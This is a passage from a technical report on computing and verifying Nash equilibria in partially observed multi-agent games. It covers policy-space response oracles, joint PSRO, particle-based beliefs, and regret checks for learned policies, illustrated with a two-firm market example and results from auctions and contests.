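In the learning algorithm, all players keep their policies fixed for a batch of episodes, apart from occasional random actions. Each player uses its own data to estimate the transitions between its windows and the rewards they bring. It then computes the value of each action and moves its policy part of the way towards the best action. Moving only part of the way prevents the players' policies from cycling as they respond to each other.

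The theorem makes two more assumptions. Every signal must have probability at least $\beta$ in every state, which players can ensure by adding noise to their signals. The learned policies must also visit the windows that a best response would visit, and a constant $\kappa$ measures how far they fall short. With high probability, at least one of the learned profiles is then an ε-Nash equilibrium. For $N$ players with at most $A$ actions and $O$ signals each, the time and the number of samples are at most of order

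$$\left(\frac{\kappa NHAO}{\beta\varepsilon}\right)^{O\left(\rho^{-1}\log\frac{A}{\beta\varepsilon}\right)}\log\frac1\delta.$$

The exponent does not contain $N$, so the bound does not grow exponentially with the number of players, unlike the bounds for the methods of Liu and Zhang and of Liu and colleagues. But it is still far from practical. The number of episodes per batch contains the factor $(A/\beta\varepsilon)^{2m}$, because the proof relies on random actions to produce every window. With two actions, $\beta=\varepsilon=0.1$ and a window of only five steps, this factor is about $10^{23}$. The guarantee also covers only the best iterate, which players who do not communicate have no obvious way to find.

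Without separate dynamics, an equilibrium of the window game need not carry over to the original game, contrary to a remark by Jordan and Kamgarpour. The following game is a counterexample. In each period a new fair coin determines the state, and both players see it. Player 2 matches the first coin and then repeats its own last action in every later period. In every period except the last, player 1 earns 1 for playing heads. In the last period, it earns 1 for matching player 2's action. Player 2 always earns nothing.

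Beliefs about the state stop depending on the past after a single step, so the bound above is zero for any window of at least two steps. But player 1 needs to remember the first coin until the end, because player 2 remembers it. If player 1's window is too short, the best it can do is play heads throughout and guess in the last period. This is an equilibrium of the window game, but player 1 would gain $1/2$ in the original game by remembering the coin. Separate signals rule out this example, so the main theorem is unaffected.

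*Divergence-Regularized Discounted Aggregation* (Lu, Zhu and Zhao, 2025) assumes neither separate dynamics nor a potential. It allows any rewards but requires each player to have finitely many actions and histories. At each history, a player gives more weight to better actions, with a penalty for moving away from a base policy. If the penalty is strong enough to outweigh the game's departure from monotonicity, play that starts in a suitable region converges exponentially fast.

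The penalty also moves the limit away from equilibrium. With two players, two actions, a uniform base policy and $\gamma=0.9$, the NashConv bound is about 14 times the penalty's strength if the limit is unique. To remove this error, Lu and colleagues make the limit the new base policy and repeat. They prove that if the successive limits converge and the dynamics without a penalty have only one rest point, the final limit is a Nash equilibrium. Every equilibrium is a rest point of these dynamics, so the second condition fails in games with several equilibria, such as the game with A and B. They do not prove that the successive limits converge, although the limits did converge in experiments on three- and four-player versions of Kuhn poker, a very small card game.

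### Hidden continuous states

All the methods above assume finitely many states. Becker and Sunberg allow a continuous state by computing beliefs for joint histories, which contain every player's signals and actions. Given all the actions, the distribution of the state doesn't depend on anyone's policy. The method approximates each distribution by $C$ sampled states, known as particles, weighted by how likely the signals are under each one. It then groups the joint histories that a player can't tell apart, so that the player's policy must be the same for every history in a group.

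This produces a finite game tree. If the payoffs in the tree are accurate to within $e_i$ for player $i$, moving a strategy profile from the tree to the original game raises its NashConv by at most $2\sum_i e_i$. The bound holds for general-sum rewards. The error tends to zero as the number of particles grows and does not depend directly on the size of the state space.

The proof requires finitely many actions and signals because the particles must be accurate for every deterministic policy at once. Becker and Sunberg's formula uses the number of histories where it should use the number of policies, so it understates how many particles are needed, but this does not affect the limit. Even with this error, the formula requires about 40 million particles to keep the basic error parameter at 1% of the largest value in a five-step game with two players, two actions and two signals. Becker and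 Sunberg describe their bounds as extremely loose.

Their solver applies to fewer games than their error bound because it uses counterfactual regret minimisation, which finds a Nash equilibrium only in two-player zero-sum games. They test it on a game of tag in which a pursuer and an evader move in a continuous plane. Each player has four moves and observes only the other's direction, to within a quarter-turn. With 100 particles and five time steps, the solver found strongly randomised policies with low exploitability. In a shorter version of the paper, Becker and Sunberg (2025) say the method remains intractable for large action spaces.

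The two firms could round their outputs and signals to a grid, which would also avoid the problem that some games with continuous signals have no equilibrium. With 11 outputs and ten signal levels per firm, each period multiplies the number of joint histories by 12,100, giving about $2.6\times10^{20}$ after five periods. The firms would then need a solver for a general-sum game tree of that size.

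## Policy-space response oracles applied to the full class of games

Policy-space response oracles (PSRO) avoid building a tree of all joint histories. *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) runs the double oracle loop on whole policies. A neural network that maps a firm's history to an output counts as one strategy, and a simulator computes what each firm earns when two networks play each other.

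Every POMG is a one-shot game over policies, so PSRO can run on any of them. Muller, Omidshafiei and colleagues write in *A Generalized Training Approach for Multiagent Learning* that PSRO applies "in principle" to general-sum games with many players. Whether it converges depends on whether the premises of the double oracle theorem hold when a strategy is a neural network.

### The loop and its meta-solver

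Lanctot and colleagues start each player with a single policy, uniformly random play, and repeat four steps:

1. Simulate every combination of stored policies and record each player's average payoff. The resulting table is the restricted game.
2. Apply a meta-solver, a rule that turns the table into a probability distribution over each player's stored policies.
3. For each player, train a new policy by reinforcement learning against opponents who draw one of their stored policies at the start of every episode.
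4. Add the new policies to the store.

The loop ends when no newly trained policy gains more than a set tolerance, or when the computing budget runs out.

The opponents' mixture stays fixed during step 3, so the learner faces a single-agent problem. When all players learn at once, each adapts to the partners it trained with. Lanctot and colleagues measured this effect in laser tag, a partially observed game on a grid. On a small map, policies from separate training runs scored 34% less together than policies from the same run, and on a larger map they scored 72% less. A parallel version of PSRO cut these losses to 5.5% and 15%.

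Several older methods are PSRO with a particular meta-solver. Putting all the probability on the newest policy gives iterated best response, equal weights give fictitious play, and a Nash equilibrium of the table gives double oracle. Lanctot and colleagues warn that responses to an exact equilibrium can overfit to the few policies it uses. Their solver, projected replicator dynamics, therefore keeps every stored policy above a minimum probability.

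The solver that guides training can differ from the one that produces the final answer. In Shapley's game, weighting the stored actions equally makes the mixture cycle forever, as in fictitious play. But both players have stored all three actions after 15 rounds, so a Nash solver applied to the payoff table for those actions finds the equilibrium immediately.

### Guarantees in finite games

PSRO reaches a Nash equilibrium in every finite game if it uses a Nash meta-solver, exact best responses and exact payoffs. This guarantee carries over from double oracle. A POMG with finitely many signals, actions and periods is a finite game because it has finitely many deterministic policies.

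As with double oracle in continuous games, approximate responses weaken this guarantee by a known amount if their error has a known bound. *Online Double Oracle* (2021) proves this for finite two-player zero-sum games. According to the PSRO survey by Bighashdel and colleagues, PSRO with a Nash solver converges in a finite game even without such a bound, provided the oracle has a non-zero probability of finding an improving deviation whenever one exists. The loop must then continue after failed attempts, because one failure doesn't prove that no improving deviation exists.

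That second condition is too weak when strategies are continuous. Suppose one player chooses $x$ in $[0,1]$ and earns $-(x-1)^2$. The player starts at $x=0$, and for each $x$ its oracle returns the point halfway between $x$ and $1/2$. Each new point increases the payoff, but the player never passes $1/2$, where its regret is still 0.25. The oracle's improvements must be close to the best possible ones, because otherwise they can shrink to zero far from equilibrium.

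Convergence also depends on the meta-solver. *Pipeline PSRO* (2020) proves that a variant called Rectified PSRO can miss the equilibrium of a symmetric zero-sum game even with exact responses. Some inexact solvers still lead to an approximate equilibrium. *Regularization for Strategy Exploration in Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (2023) uses one that stops once regret within the restricted game falls to a threshold $\lambda$. With exact responses, PSRO then ends with a set of policies that contains a $\lambda$-Nash equilibrium of the full game, provided the solver can reach that threshold.

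No meta-solver that uses only the payoff table is fast in every game. *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proves that for any such solver and any $N$, there is a symmetric zero-sum game with $N$ strategies in which PSRO either fails or has to add them all. This can happen even when the equilibrium uses a single strategy. In such a game with $N=100$, the solver needs at least 99 additions, whereas one designed with knowledge of the full game needs at most three.

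A practical remedy is to train several candidate policies per round and keep the one whose addition leaves the policy set least exploitable. The convergence proof for this method assumes exact responses and zero-sum payoffs.

### Joint PSRO

With general-sum payoffs, finding a Nash equilibrium of the table in step 2 is PPAD-complete. Marris, Muller and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Agent Training beyond Zero-Sum with Correlated Equilibrium Meta-Solvers*, avoid this step by changing the target. In joint PSRO, the meta-solver chooses one distribution $\sigma$ over profiles of stored policies, and a trusted device draws a profile and tells each player its part. For a coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE), $\sigma$ must satisfy

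$$\sum_{\pi}\sigma(\pi)\big[V_i(\pi_i',\pi_{-i})-V_i(\pi)\big]\le 0$$

for every player $i$ and stored policy $\pi_i'$.

These conditions are linear in the unknown probabilities. If each firm has 30 stored policies, there are 900 probabilities and 60 inequalities, so the problem is easy to solve as a linear program. A Nash equilibrium must satisfy the same inequalities and also have the form $\sigma(\pi)=\sigma_1(\pi_1)\sigma_2(\pi_2)$, which multiplies unknowns together and makes the problem hard.

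Each player then trains a best response to the other players' part of $\sigma$. A second version targets the stricter correlated equilibrium and needs a separate response for each policy the device might recommend, which means up to 30 per firm in this example.

Marris and colleagues prove that the first version converges to a CCE and the second to a correlated equilibrium, in exponential time at worst. They say the method can solve stochastic and partially observed games, but the proof requires a finite number of deterministic policies. Their experiments also use exact responses and exact payoffs.

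The published proof does not cover the two firms because continuous outputs allow infinitely many deterministic policies. For the CCE version, this report extends the proof to infinitely many policies using the compactness argument behind the double oracle theorem. If the policies form a compact set and payoffs are continuous, joint distributions have convergent subsequences, and the CCE inequalities still hold in the limit.

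A CCE in the firms' market may still not be a Nash equilibrium. Suppose the firms play once, with demand known to be 0.5, and the device assigns outputs of 1 and $2/3$, choosing at random which firm gets which. Total output is always $5/3$, and each firm earns 0.694 on average. A firm that commits in advance to a fixed output faces an average rival output of $5/6$ and can earn at most 0.694, so joint PSRO could stop at this assignment. But if the firms drew their outputs independently with the same probabilities, each would earn 0.667 and could gain 0.028 by always producing $5/6$. The correlated-equilibrium version excludes the device's assignment, because a firm told to produce 1 would know its rival's output and prefer to produce 0.917.

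*Neural Population Learning beyond Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Liu, Marris and colleagues, 2024) scales joint PSRO up to games much closer to the full class. It applies the method to continuous control of simulated bodies and to capture-the-flag with partial visual observations. One shared network represents all the policies, so new policies can reuse skills such as movement and memory.

Sharing weights between policies can undermine the convergence proof. In an example from Liu and colleagues, player 1 announces one of three directions and player 2 earns a reward for choosing a different one. If player 1 always announces left, player 2 never trains on the other two announcements. Later training can change how the shared network responds to them, which alters an opponent policy that was meant to stay fixed. Liu and colleagues therefore freeze a copy of the network in each round and train the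 new version to reproduce the old policies. They prove convergence to a CCE if this copying is exact, but training on samples makes it only approximate.

### Two firms with a fixed class of networks

Kroupa and Votroubek state the double oracle theorem for continuous games but do not apply it to policies in a POMG. The following application to the two firms, including its calculations, is this report's own.

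Give each firm a recurrent network, which carries a memory vector $z_t$ from one period to the next:

$$z_t=\tanh(Wz_{t-1}+Uo_t+b),\qquad a_t=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(v\cdot z_t+c)}}.$$

The first formula updates the memory with the new signal, and the second turns the memory into an output between 0 and 1. The network does not need its past outputs as input, because its past signals determine them. With 16 memory units, the network has 305 weights. If we restrict every weight to $[-B,B]$, a pure strategy is a point in a 305-dimensional cube, which is a compact subset of Euclidean space, so the first premise holds.

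The second premise is that profit changes continuously with the weights. With uniform initial demand, firm $i$'s expected profit through period $T$ is

$$\int\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^t r_i(s_t,a_t)\prod_{t=0}^{T}Z(o_{1,t}\mid s_t)\,Z(o_{2,t}\mid s_t)\prod_{t=0}^{T-1}p(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)\,ds\,do,$$

where $Z$ is the signal density and the $a_t$ are the networks' outputs. For any fixed path of demand and signals, each factor is bounded and varies continuously with the weights, and so the integral does too. As in the existence proof, discounting makes the periods after $T$ negligible, whatever the weights: with $\gamma=0.9$ and $T=100$, they add less than 0.0005. Total profit is therefore continuous.

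The continuous output layer is essential because, without it, a tiny change in a network's parameters can make expected profit jump. Suppose a firm produces 1 when $w(o-\frac12)+b$ is positive and 0 otherwise. With $w=0$, moving $b$ from just above zero to just below it switches the firm from always producing 1 to always producing 0. If its rival produces 0.5 in a one-period market, the firm's expected profit falls from 1 to 0. A network that chooses the highest-scoring of several fixed output levels can have the same problem. Drawing the level at random, with probabilities that vary smoothly with the scores, restores continuity.

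The firms therefore play a continuous game over networks. If PSRO computes best responses, payoffs and the equilibria of the restricted games exactly, every accumulation point of its mixtures is a Nash equilibrium of that game. For any $\varepsilon>0$, it stops after finitely many rounds and gives each firm a finite mixture of networks, such that neither firm can gain more than $\varepsilon$ by switching to another network in the class.

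A one-period market with a two-weight policy shows the process. Let firm $i$ produce $\alpha_i+\beta_i(o_i-\frac12)$, with $\alpha_i$ in $[0.7,0.9]$ and $\beta_i$ in $[0,0.2]$. If demand is uniform, its expected profit is

$$\alpha_i(2.5-\alpha_i-\alpha_j)+\frac{\beta_i}{48}-\frac{\beta_i^2}{12}-\frac{\beta_i\beta_j}{192}.$$

If both firms start by producing 0.75 whatever their signal, PSRO proceeds as follows.

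| Round | Both firms' policy $(\alpha,\beta)$ | Best response $(\alpha,\beta)$ | Each firm's regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75, 0 | 0.875, 0.125 | 0.0169 |
| 2 | 0.875, 0.125 | 0.8125, 0.1211 | 0.0039 |
| 3 | 0.8125, 0.1211 | 0.8438, 0.1212 | 0.00098 |
| 4 | 0.8438, 0.1212 | 0.8281, 0.1212 | 0.00024 |

The policies approach $\alpha=5/6$ and $\beta=4/33$, the one-period equilibrium given earlier. In this market, the best response to a linear policy is also linear, so the limit is an equilibrium even when players can deviate to nonlinear policies.

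In general, the theorem covers only deviations within the chosen class. If the firms had to ignore their signals, PSRO would converge to each firm producing $5/6$. Neither could gain by choosing another constant output, but a firm allowed to use its signal could gain 0.0013. For the many-period market, the loss from a 16-unit memory is unknown.

The theorem also gives no convergence rate. The crude bound for Lipschitz payoffs, of order $(L/\varepsilon)^d$ rounds, is too large to be useful when $d$ is the number of network weights. Even if $L/\varepsilon$ were only 10, the bound for a network with 305 weights would be of order $10^{305}$ rounds.

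### What training leaves uncertified

The theorem requires a globally best network in every round. In firm 1's training problem, the hidden state consists of demand, the rival's memory vector and the network the rival drew from its stored set. This state has a fixed size, unlike a full history, but planning under partial observation is still hard in general, even for one agent. Profit is also not concave in the network's weights, so training can stop at a network that is not globally best.

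For example, suppose each firm in the one-period market produces $\alpha+w\tanh(u(o-\frac12))$, with $\alpha=5/6$ and $w=u=0$. The gradient of profit is then zero in all three weights. Changing $w$ alone has no effect because $u$ is zero, and changing $u$ alone has no effect because $w$ is zero. Gradient training stays there and finds no improvement, although a firm could gain about 0.0013 by changing $w$ and $u$ together. Random starting weights avoid this problem but don't guarantee that the result is globally best.

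The trained response, the solver and the simulated payoffs affect the guarantee differently. Let $\sigma$ be the mixture that the solver returns, and let $\hat g_i$ be the gain that simulation shows for player $i$'s trained response. Suppose every simulated payoff is within $\eta$ of its true value and the response falls short of the best by $\delta_i$. Then

$$\rho_i(\sigma)\le\hat g_i+2\eta+\delta_i.$$

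The first term is known, and the second shrinks with more simulation. The third is unknown for a trained network, so a small measured gain does not show that the regret is small. The survey by Bighashdel and colleagues calls a profile a "resource-bounded" Nash equilibrium if a given amount of search has found no profitable deviation from it.

Solver error does not appear in this bound, because the gain is measured from whatever mixture the solver returns. Solver error can still prevent progress, since responses to a poor mixture may not help. Regret matching and Hedge, two of the meta-solvers that Lanctot and colleagues tried, are no-regret rules, which guarantee only a CCE in general-sum games. An exact solver avoids this problem but may take exponential time.

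Estimating payoffs can require many simulations. With 30 networks for each of two firms, the table has 900 combinations. If $\gamma=0.9$, total profit lies between 0 and 20, and Hoeffding's inequality guarantees that about 900,000 simulated episodes per combination will make every estimate accurate to 0.05 with 95% probability. Fewer episodes may be enough, because actual profits vary much less than this range allows. With five firms and the same number of networks per firm, the table would have 24 million combinations.

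Small errors can also change which policies the solver selects. In round 3 of the example, each firm's newest policy earns only about 0.000001 more than its previous one against a rival using its newest policy. Independent simulations would need tens of billions of plays to detect this difference. A wrong choice barely lowers a firm's payoff in that round, but it changes the mixture that the next response trains against.

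In *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response*, Bighashdel, Simão and Oliehoek (2026) try to reduce the number of samples the response step needs. They collect episodes once under the current mixture and train every player's response from the same data. The data may not include the actions a best response would take. For example, if the firms' stored policies all produce between 0.8 and 0.9, no episode shows what happens if a firm produces 0.5.

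One remedy perturbs the players' actions during data collection, and it gave the best trade-off between accuracy and data in the paper's experiments. Another returns to separate training in some rounds, and it nearly matched standard PSRO with far fewer episodes. In continuous environments, Bighashdel and colleagues could only approximate NashConv by using trained responses. They also assume that the state contains all relevant history, which does not hold when firms have private signals.

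Some action sets need a different oracle. *CyGym* (2025) models a partially observed contest over a computer network in which an action can select any subset of devices. Its method replaces the usual reinforcement learning oracle with a beam search guided by learned action values, which examines only some of the possible subsets.

*Games Over Observation Spaces in Multi-Agent Capture the Flag* (Frost, Amir and Bopardikar, 2026) applies a double oracle method to a zero-sum game and calls the result an "approximate empirical equilibrium". The defence chooses what each defender can see, using an oracle trained by deep reinforcement learning. The attackers choose from a finite library of rules, and their oracle checks every rule. On a street map with 200 locations, the method cut the expected number of captures from two to zero.

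The defence cannot do better than zero captures, so a better defence oracle would not improve the result. If the payoff estimates are right and no attacking rule scores above zero, neither side can gain by changing strategy. The two firms' equilibrium cannot be checked this way, because each firm earns less in it than the highest profit the market allows.

Research on meta-solvers often removes these sources of error on purpose. In *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models*, Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite the code of meta-solvers and kept the versions that performed well. They let the solver used in training differ from the one used for the final answer, and tested the resulting solvers on 18 small games. They computed responses and payoffs exactly to isolate the effect of the meta-solver, so the tests do not show how the solvers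 perform with trained responses.

### Allowing every policy

Without a fixed class of networks, a deterministic policy can be any measurable rule from histories to outputs. Whether the set of policies is compact depends on the distance used. Suppose that under policy $k$ the firm produces 1 in the first period if the $k$-th binary digit of its signal is 1, and 0 otherwise. Any two of these policies differ on half of all signals, so their average difference in output is $1/2$. If distance is measured by this average, no subsequence converges, so the set is not compact.

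The existence proof avoided this problem by comparing policies through their joint distributions of signals and outputs. In that distance, the set of all policies, including randomised ones, is compact, and the firms' profits are continuous. Kroupa and Votroubek state their theorem for subsets of Euclidean space, but the proof uses only compactness, continuity and a distance, so it extends to the two firms with no limit on their policies. With exact responses, payoffs and restricted equilibria, double oracle therefore converges to Nash equilibria that hold against every history-dependent deviation. This extension is also derived here.

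By the same continuity, a small change in a firm's policy changes its profit only slightly, whatever its rival does. As the memory and the weight limit grow, networks can approximate every policy arbitrarily well in this distance. For any $\varepsilon>0$, an equilibrium among large enough networks is therefore an ε-Nash equilibrium among all policies. The argument gives no bound on the required network size.

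These results depend on the firms' private signals. Suppose instead that both firms see the market price and produce $1/2$ in the first period, so the price reveals initial demand exactly. In the second period, policy $k$ produces 1 if the $k$-th binary digit of that demand is 1, and 0 otherwise. It produces $1/2$ in every later period.

If both firms use the same digit, their second-period outputs are always equal, and the average product of the two outputs is $1/2$. If they use different digits, the average product is $1/4$. Firm 1's expected total profit is therefore $\gamma/4$ lower when firm 2 uses the same digit than when it uses a different one.

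In this version of the market, no distance makes the set of policies compact and profits continuous at the same time. If one did, some subsequence of the digit policies would converge to a policy $f$. Firm 1's profit would then converge to its profit when both firms use $f$, whether each policy in the subsequence is paired with itself or with the next one. But the profits from these two pairings always differ by $\gamma/4$, which is a contradiction.

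Networks with a fixed weight limit still satisfy both premises in this market, because they cannot respond to ever finer digits of the price. As the limit rises, they can respond to more digits, and the argument that linked large networks to all policies no longer holds. The double oracle theorem therefore does not establish convergence for unrestricted policies, although the method might still converge.

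*Conservative Policy Iteration For Zero-Sum POSGs* (2026) also relies on a compact policy space to prove that a continuous-time learning rule converges to the set of Nash equilibria in zero-sum partially observed games.

In some games, double oracle over all policies cannot find an ε-equilibrium for small $\varepsilon$. Simon and Tomkowicz's one-period game, for example, has no measurable one. Every restricted game is finite and has an equilibrium, so the loop can always continue. If it stopped with a small enough tolerance, its last profile would be an ε-equilibrium of the full game, which does not exist. So even with perfect oracles, it would add policies forever, and in every round some player's regret would remain above that tolerance.

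## Checking a learned strategy profile when no theorem applies

PSRO, policy gradients and neural fictitious play can run on games that no convergence theorem covers, and they always return some profile. The regret of that profile is still well defined, and a user can try to measure it after training. The usual test is to search for a profitable deviation. Finding one shows that the profile is not a Nash equilibrium, but failing to find one proves little. More thorough tests exist for games with few stages, and most of their results are for auctions and contests.

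### Training a challenger

The usual test takes one player at a time:

1. Freeze the learned policies of all players.
2. Train a new policy for this player from scratch against the others' frozen policies.
3. Simulate new episodes, and compare the average payoff of the new policy, the challenger, with that of the frozen policy it would replace.

Any gain found this way is one the player could obtain, so it is a lower bound on regret, apart from simulation noise. Step 3 needs new episodes because a challenger's high score in training may be partly due to luck.

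Suppose the two firms play once with demand known to be 0.5, and training has left both producing 0.625. Each firm's true regret is about 0.098. We then train a challenger by gradient ascent from 0.625 with a step size of 0.01.

| Training steps | Challenger's output | Measured gain |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.655 | 0.018 |
| 20 | 0.729 | 0.054 |
| 100 | 0.896 | 0.096 |
| Exact best response | 0.938 | 0.098 |

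With a tolerance of 0.02, the profile passes the test after five steps and fails after 20. The firms behave the same way in every row, and only the challenger has improved.

Longer training solves the problem here, but it may not in a game with many periods. Suppose a player's current policy earns 0.5. Another policy would earn 1 by choosing the right sequence of 20 binary actions, but any other sequence earns nothing. A challenger that explores at random finds the right sequence with probability $2^{-20}$ per episode, so there is a 39% chance that it never finds it in a million episodes. In that case, the measured gain is zero, although the regret is 0.5.

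If a search for profitable deviations finds none, the profile is a resource-bounded Nash equilibrium in the sense used in the PSRO survey by Bighashdel and colleagues. Oliehoek and colleagues introduced the term in 2019. Whether a profile qualifies depends on the search as well as the game, so more episodes, a larger network or a different training algorithm can reveal a deviation that disqualifies it. Training several challengers with different methods and keeping the largest gain makes the test stronger, but that gain is still only a lower bound on what a player could gain by deviating.

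### Diffusion policies and their measured gaps

Two recent methods for continuous actions show how much the check depends on the challenger. Both use diffusion policies, which turn random noise into an action through a series of small corrections. A diffusion policy can represent a strategy that goes either left or right but never straight ahead, which a standard network for continuous actions cannot do because it outputs a single bell curve.

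In DiffFP, Karthikeyan and Pant train the best responses of fictitious play as diffusion policies, which generate actions by removing noise. They test the method on a car race and two particle games. In one particle game, a team tries to reach a landmark while misleading an adversary about which landmark is the target. In the other, three pursuers chase one evader. The baselines run the same fictitious play loop with TD3 and SAC, two standard reinforcement learning algorithms for continuous actions, and with QSM, which also uses diffusion policies.

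Karthikeyan and Pant measured NashConv, which they call exploitability, with trained best responses and normalised rewards. DiffFP had the lowest exploitability in their comparisons. In the race, TD3 and SAC also appeared to converge by this measure, but the TD3 cars drove in loops without making progress and the SAC cars often left the track. A competent driver in place of either would earn much more reward, so the low exploitability probably reflects weak trained best responses. This is especially likely if TD3 and SAC trained the best responses to their own profiles, because neither had learned to drive the track.

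Head-to-head results avoid this problem, but good results against three particular opponents don't limit how much a fourth could gain. When cars started behind the race leader, DiffFP closed the gap or overtook in 12 of 20 trials and QSM in 3. With several unfamiliar cars on the track, DiffFP crashed in 4 of 20 trials and QSM in 11. In the landmark game, DiffFP's team won 75 to 79 of 100 games against the baselines' adversaries, while the baselines' teams won 50 to 63 against DiffFP's adversary. The chase results were closer, with DiffFP's evader escaping QSM's pursuers in 64 of 100 games and QSM's evader escaping DiffFP's pursuers in 68.

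The policies in these tests also use only the current observation, so the measured exploitability does not cover challengers that use memory. The method is meant for zero-sum games, but Karthikeyan and Pant describe the race as general-sum, and fictitious play has no general convergence guarantee in general-sum games, even with exact best responses.

Wang, Satish and colleagues (2026), in *DiffNash*, replace fictitious play with online mirror descent, which extends multiplicative weights to continuous actions. Each player updates its density over actions by

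$$\pi_i^{k+1}(a)\;\propto\;\pi_i^k(a)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{1}{\eta}\,u_i(a;\pi_{-i}^k)\Big),$$

where $u_i(a;\pi_{-i}^k)$ is the expected payoff of action $a$ against the opponent's current strategy and $\eta$ controls the size of the update. Diffusion models normally learn from samples of the distribution they should imitate, but no such samples exist for the new density. DiffNash samples actions from the current policy instead and gives each one a weight of $\exp(u_i/\eta)$ in the training loss. It also reuses old actions, reweighted to correct for how the policy has changed since.

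The games are one-shot and have two players. Compared with the strongest baseline, DiffNash reduced the Nash gap (another name for NashConv) by 35.6% in a forest protection game and by 24.7% in a continuous version of Colonel Blotto, where players divide a budget among several contests. Computing the gap exactly requires solving a best-response problem that Wang and colleagues describe as intractable, so any reported gap is an approximation.

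When that approximation comes from a search for deviations, a percentage reduction in the measured gap compares two lower bounds. Suppose two profiles both have a true gap of 1, but the search finds a gain of 0.8 against the first and 0.52 against the second. The measured gap is 35% smaller for the second profile, although both are equally far from equilibrium.

To follow training over time, Wang and colleagues instead use a Cournot game in which two firms choose outputs for several separate markets. The game's only equilibrium has a known formula, so they can measure the distance to it without a challenger. Over 600 iterations, mirror descent approached the equilibrium much faster than fictitious play, which made little progress with 30 markets. This measure is more reliable than an estimated gap, but it requires a game whose equilibrium is known.

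### Bounding regret from above

Certifying a profile requires a bound on the gain from every deviation, including untested ones. In a one-shot game with a single continuous action, a grid and a bound on the slope of the payoff are enough. If firm 2 produces 0.625, firm 1's profit from output $x$ is $x(1.875-x)$, whose slope is at most 1.875 in absolute value on $[0,1]$. With grid points 0.1 apart, the best grid output gains 0.096. Every other output is within 0.05 of a grid point, so it gains at most $0.05\times1.875\approx0.094$ more than the best grid output. Regret is therefore between 0.096 and 0.19. With points 0.01 apart, it is between 0.0976 and 0.107.

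In a game with several stages, there are far too many policies to check one by one. Pieroth, Kohring and Bichler (2023), in *Equilibrium Computation in Multi-Stage Auctions and Contests*, avoid listing them by working backwards through a simulated game tree. Their method covers general-sum games with continuous signals and actions and a fixed number of stages. It checks one player at a time:

1. Divide the player's possible signals into cells, and its actions into a grid. The player may now choose only one grid action for each cell.
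2. Draw many initial states. At each stage, sample the opponents' actions from their learned policies, and continue the simulation separately for every grid action of the player being checked.
3. At the last stage, find the action with the highest average payoff in each cell. Do the same for the stage before, assuming the best choices afterwards, and continue back to the start.
4. Subtract the average payoff of the player's learned policy from the payoff of the policy found in step 3. The difference is the estimated loss.

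Unlike a trained challenger, this search tries every combination of grid actions, so it cannot stop at a local optimum or fail to explore a promising sequence. In the earlier example with 20 binary actions, it would find the right sequence, but it would have to simulate all of the roughly one million possible sequences.

### What the verifier guarantees

Pieroth and colleagues prove that the estimated loss becomes an upper bound in a limit, first as the number of simulations grows and then as the grid becomes finer. The bound covers deviations to deterministic policies that are Lipschitz in the signals. The theorem assumes that:

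- signals and actions lie in bounded intervals, and players have perfect recall;
- the opponents' policies are Lipschitz;
- signals and the probabilities of chance events respond to earlier actions in a Lipschitz way;
- payoffs are continuous.

One of their examples shows why the opponents' policies must be regular. A leader acts, and a follower responds with 1 if the leader's action was exactly $\sqrt2$ and with −1 otherwise. The leader's payoff equals the follower's response. No grid with spacing $2^{-D}$ contains $\sqrt2$, so the verifier estimates the leader's best payoff as −1 on every such grid, although the true value is 1.

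With unlimited simulations, the estimate on a given grid equals the gain from the best policy that uses one grid action per cell. That policy is a possible deviation, so its gain is a lower bound on regret, just like a challenger's. An upper bound would also need an error term for the actions between grid points, like the 0.094 in the market example, and continuity of payoffs alone does not provide one. With few simulations, the estimate can be too high, because choosing the highest of many noisy averages favours actions that happened to do well.

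The computation required grows exponentially with the number of stages. With 64 grid actions per stage, a two-stage game can require 4,096 complete histories for each initial state, and a four-stage game 16.8 million. Pieroth and colleagues therefore used only 16 grid points for their four-stage auction, which reduces the number to 65,536. On a single graphics processor, verification took about two minutes for two stages and about five hours for four.

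If the two firms' market ended after a few periods and the firms used smooth networks, it would satisfy the theorem's assumptions. Checking only deterministic Lipschitz deviations would then be enough, because a firm using them can get as close to the best-response profit as desired. But with $\gamma=0.9$, the first four periods carry only about a third of the total discounted weight, and a six-period version on the 64-point grid would need 69 billion histories for each initial state.

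### Losses in auctions and contests

Pieroth and colleagues trained neural networks with two policy gradient algorithms, REINFORCE and PPO, on three kinds of game and applied the verifier to the results. In sequential auctions, bidders who each want one item compete for several items sold one after another. In elimination contests, four players compete in two pairs in a first round where everyone pays their bid, and the winners meet in a final. In price competition, a leader posts a price, a follower sees it and posts its own, and the lower price wins the market, with ties going to the follower.

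The simplest version of each game has a known equilibrium. For example, when three bidders with values drawn uniformly from $[0,1]$ compete for two items and each winner pays its own bid, in equilibrium they bid a third of their value in the first auction and half in the second. PPO's bids in the auctions with this payment rule differed from the equilibrium bids by a root mean square of about 0.005 with one, two or four stages.

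The table gives the verifier's average estimates for PPO. Some of the games have no known equilibrium.

| Game | Estimated loss |
|---|---|
| Winner pays own bid; 1, 2 and 4 stages | 0.0003, 0.0003, −0.0016 |
| Winner pays second-highest bid; 1, 2 and 4 stages | 0.0000, 0.0020, 0.0039 |
| Contest with two weak and two strong players | 0.0040 to 0.0081 |
| Contest with correlated estimates of the prize, revealed before the final | 0.0167 |
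| Price competition, leader and follower | 0.0008, −0.0031 |
| Price competition with an uncertain common cost, follower | −0.0863 |

A bidder in the two-stage second-price auction expects to earn about 0.25, so a loss of 0.0020 is less than 1% of that amount.

True regret is never negative. A negative estimate means that the learned policy did better than every policy on the grid, so the grid was too coarse to measure the loss. The follower in the price competition shows how large a loss a coarse grid can miss. Against the leader's known equilibrium strategy, PPO's follower earned 0.0435 less than the equilibrium follower, about 2% of its payoff of 2.27. The verifier tested PPO's follower against the learned leader and estimated a loss of −0.0031. A likely reason is that the follower often does best by matching the leader's price exactly. A grid policy sets one price per cell, so it can't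 do this and has to undercut the leader slightly for most prices in the cell.

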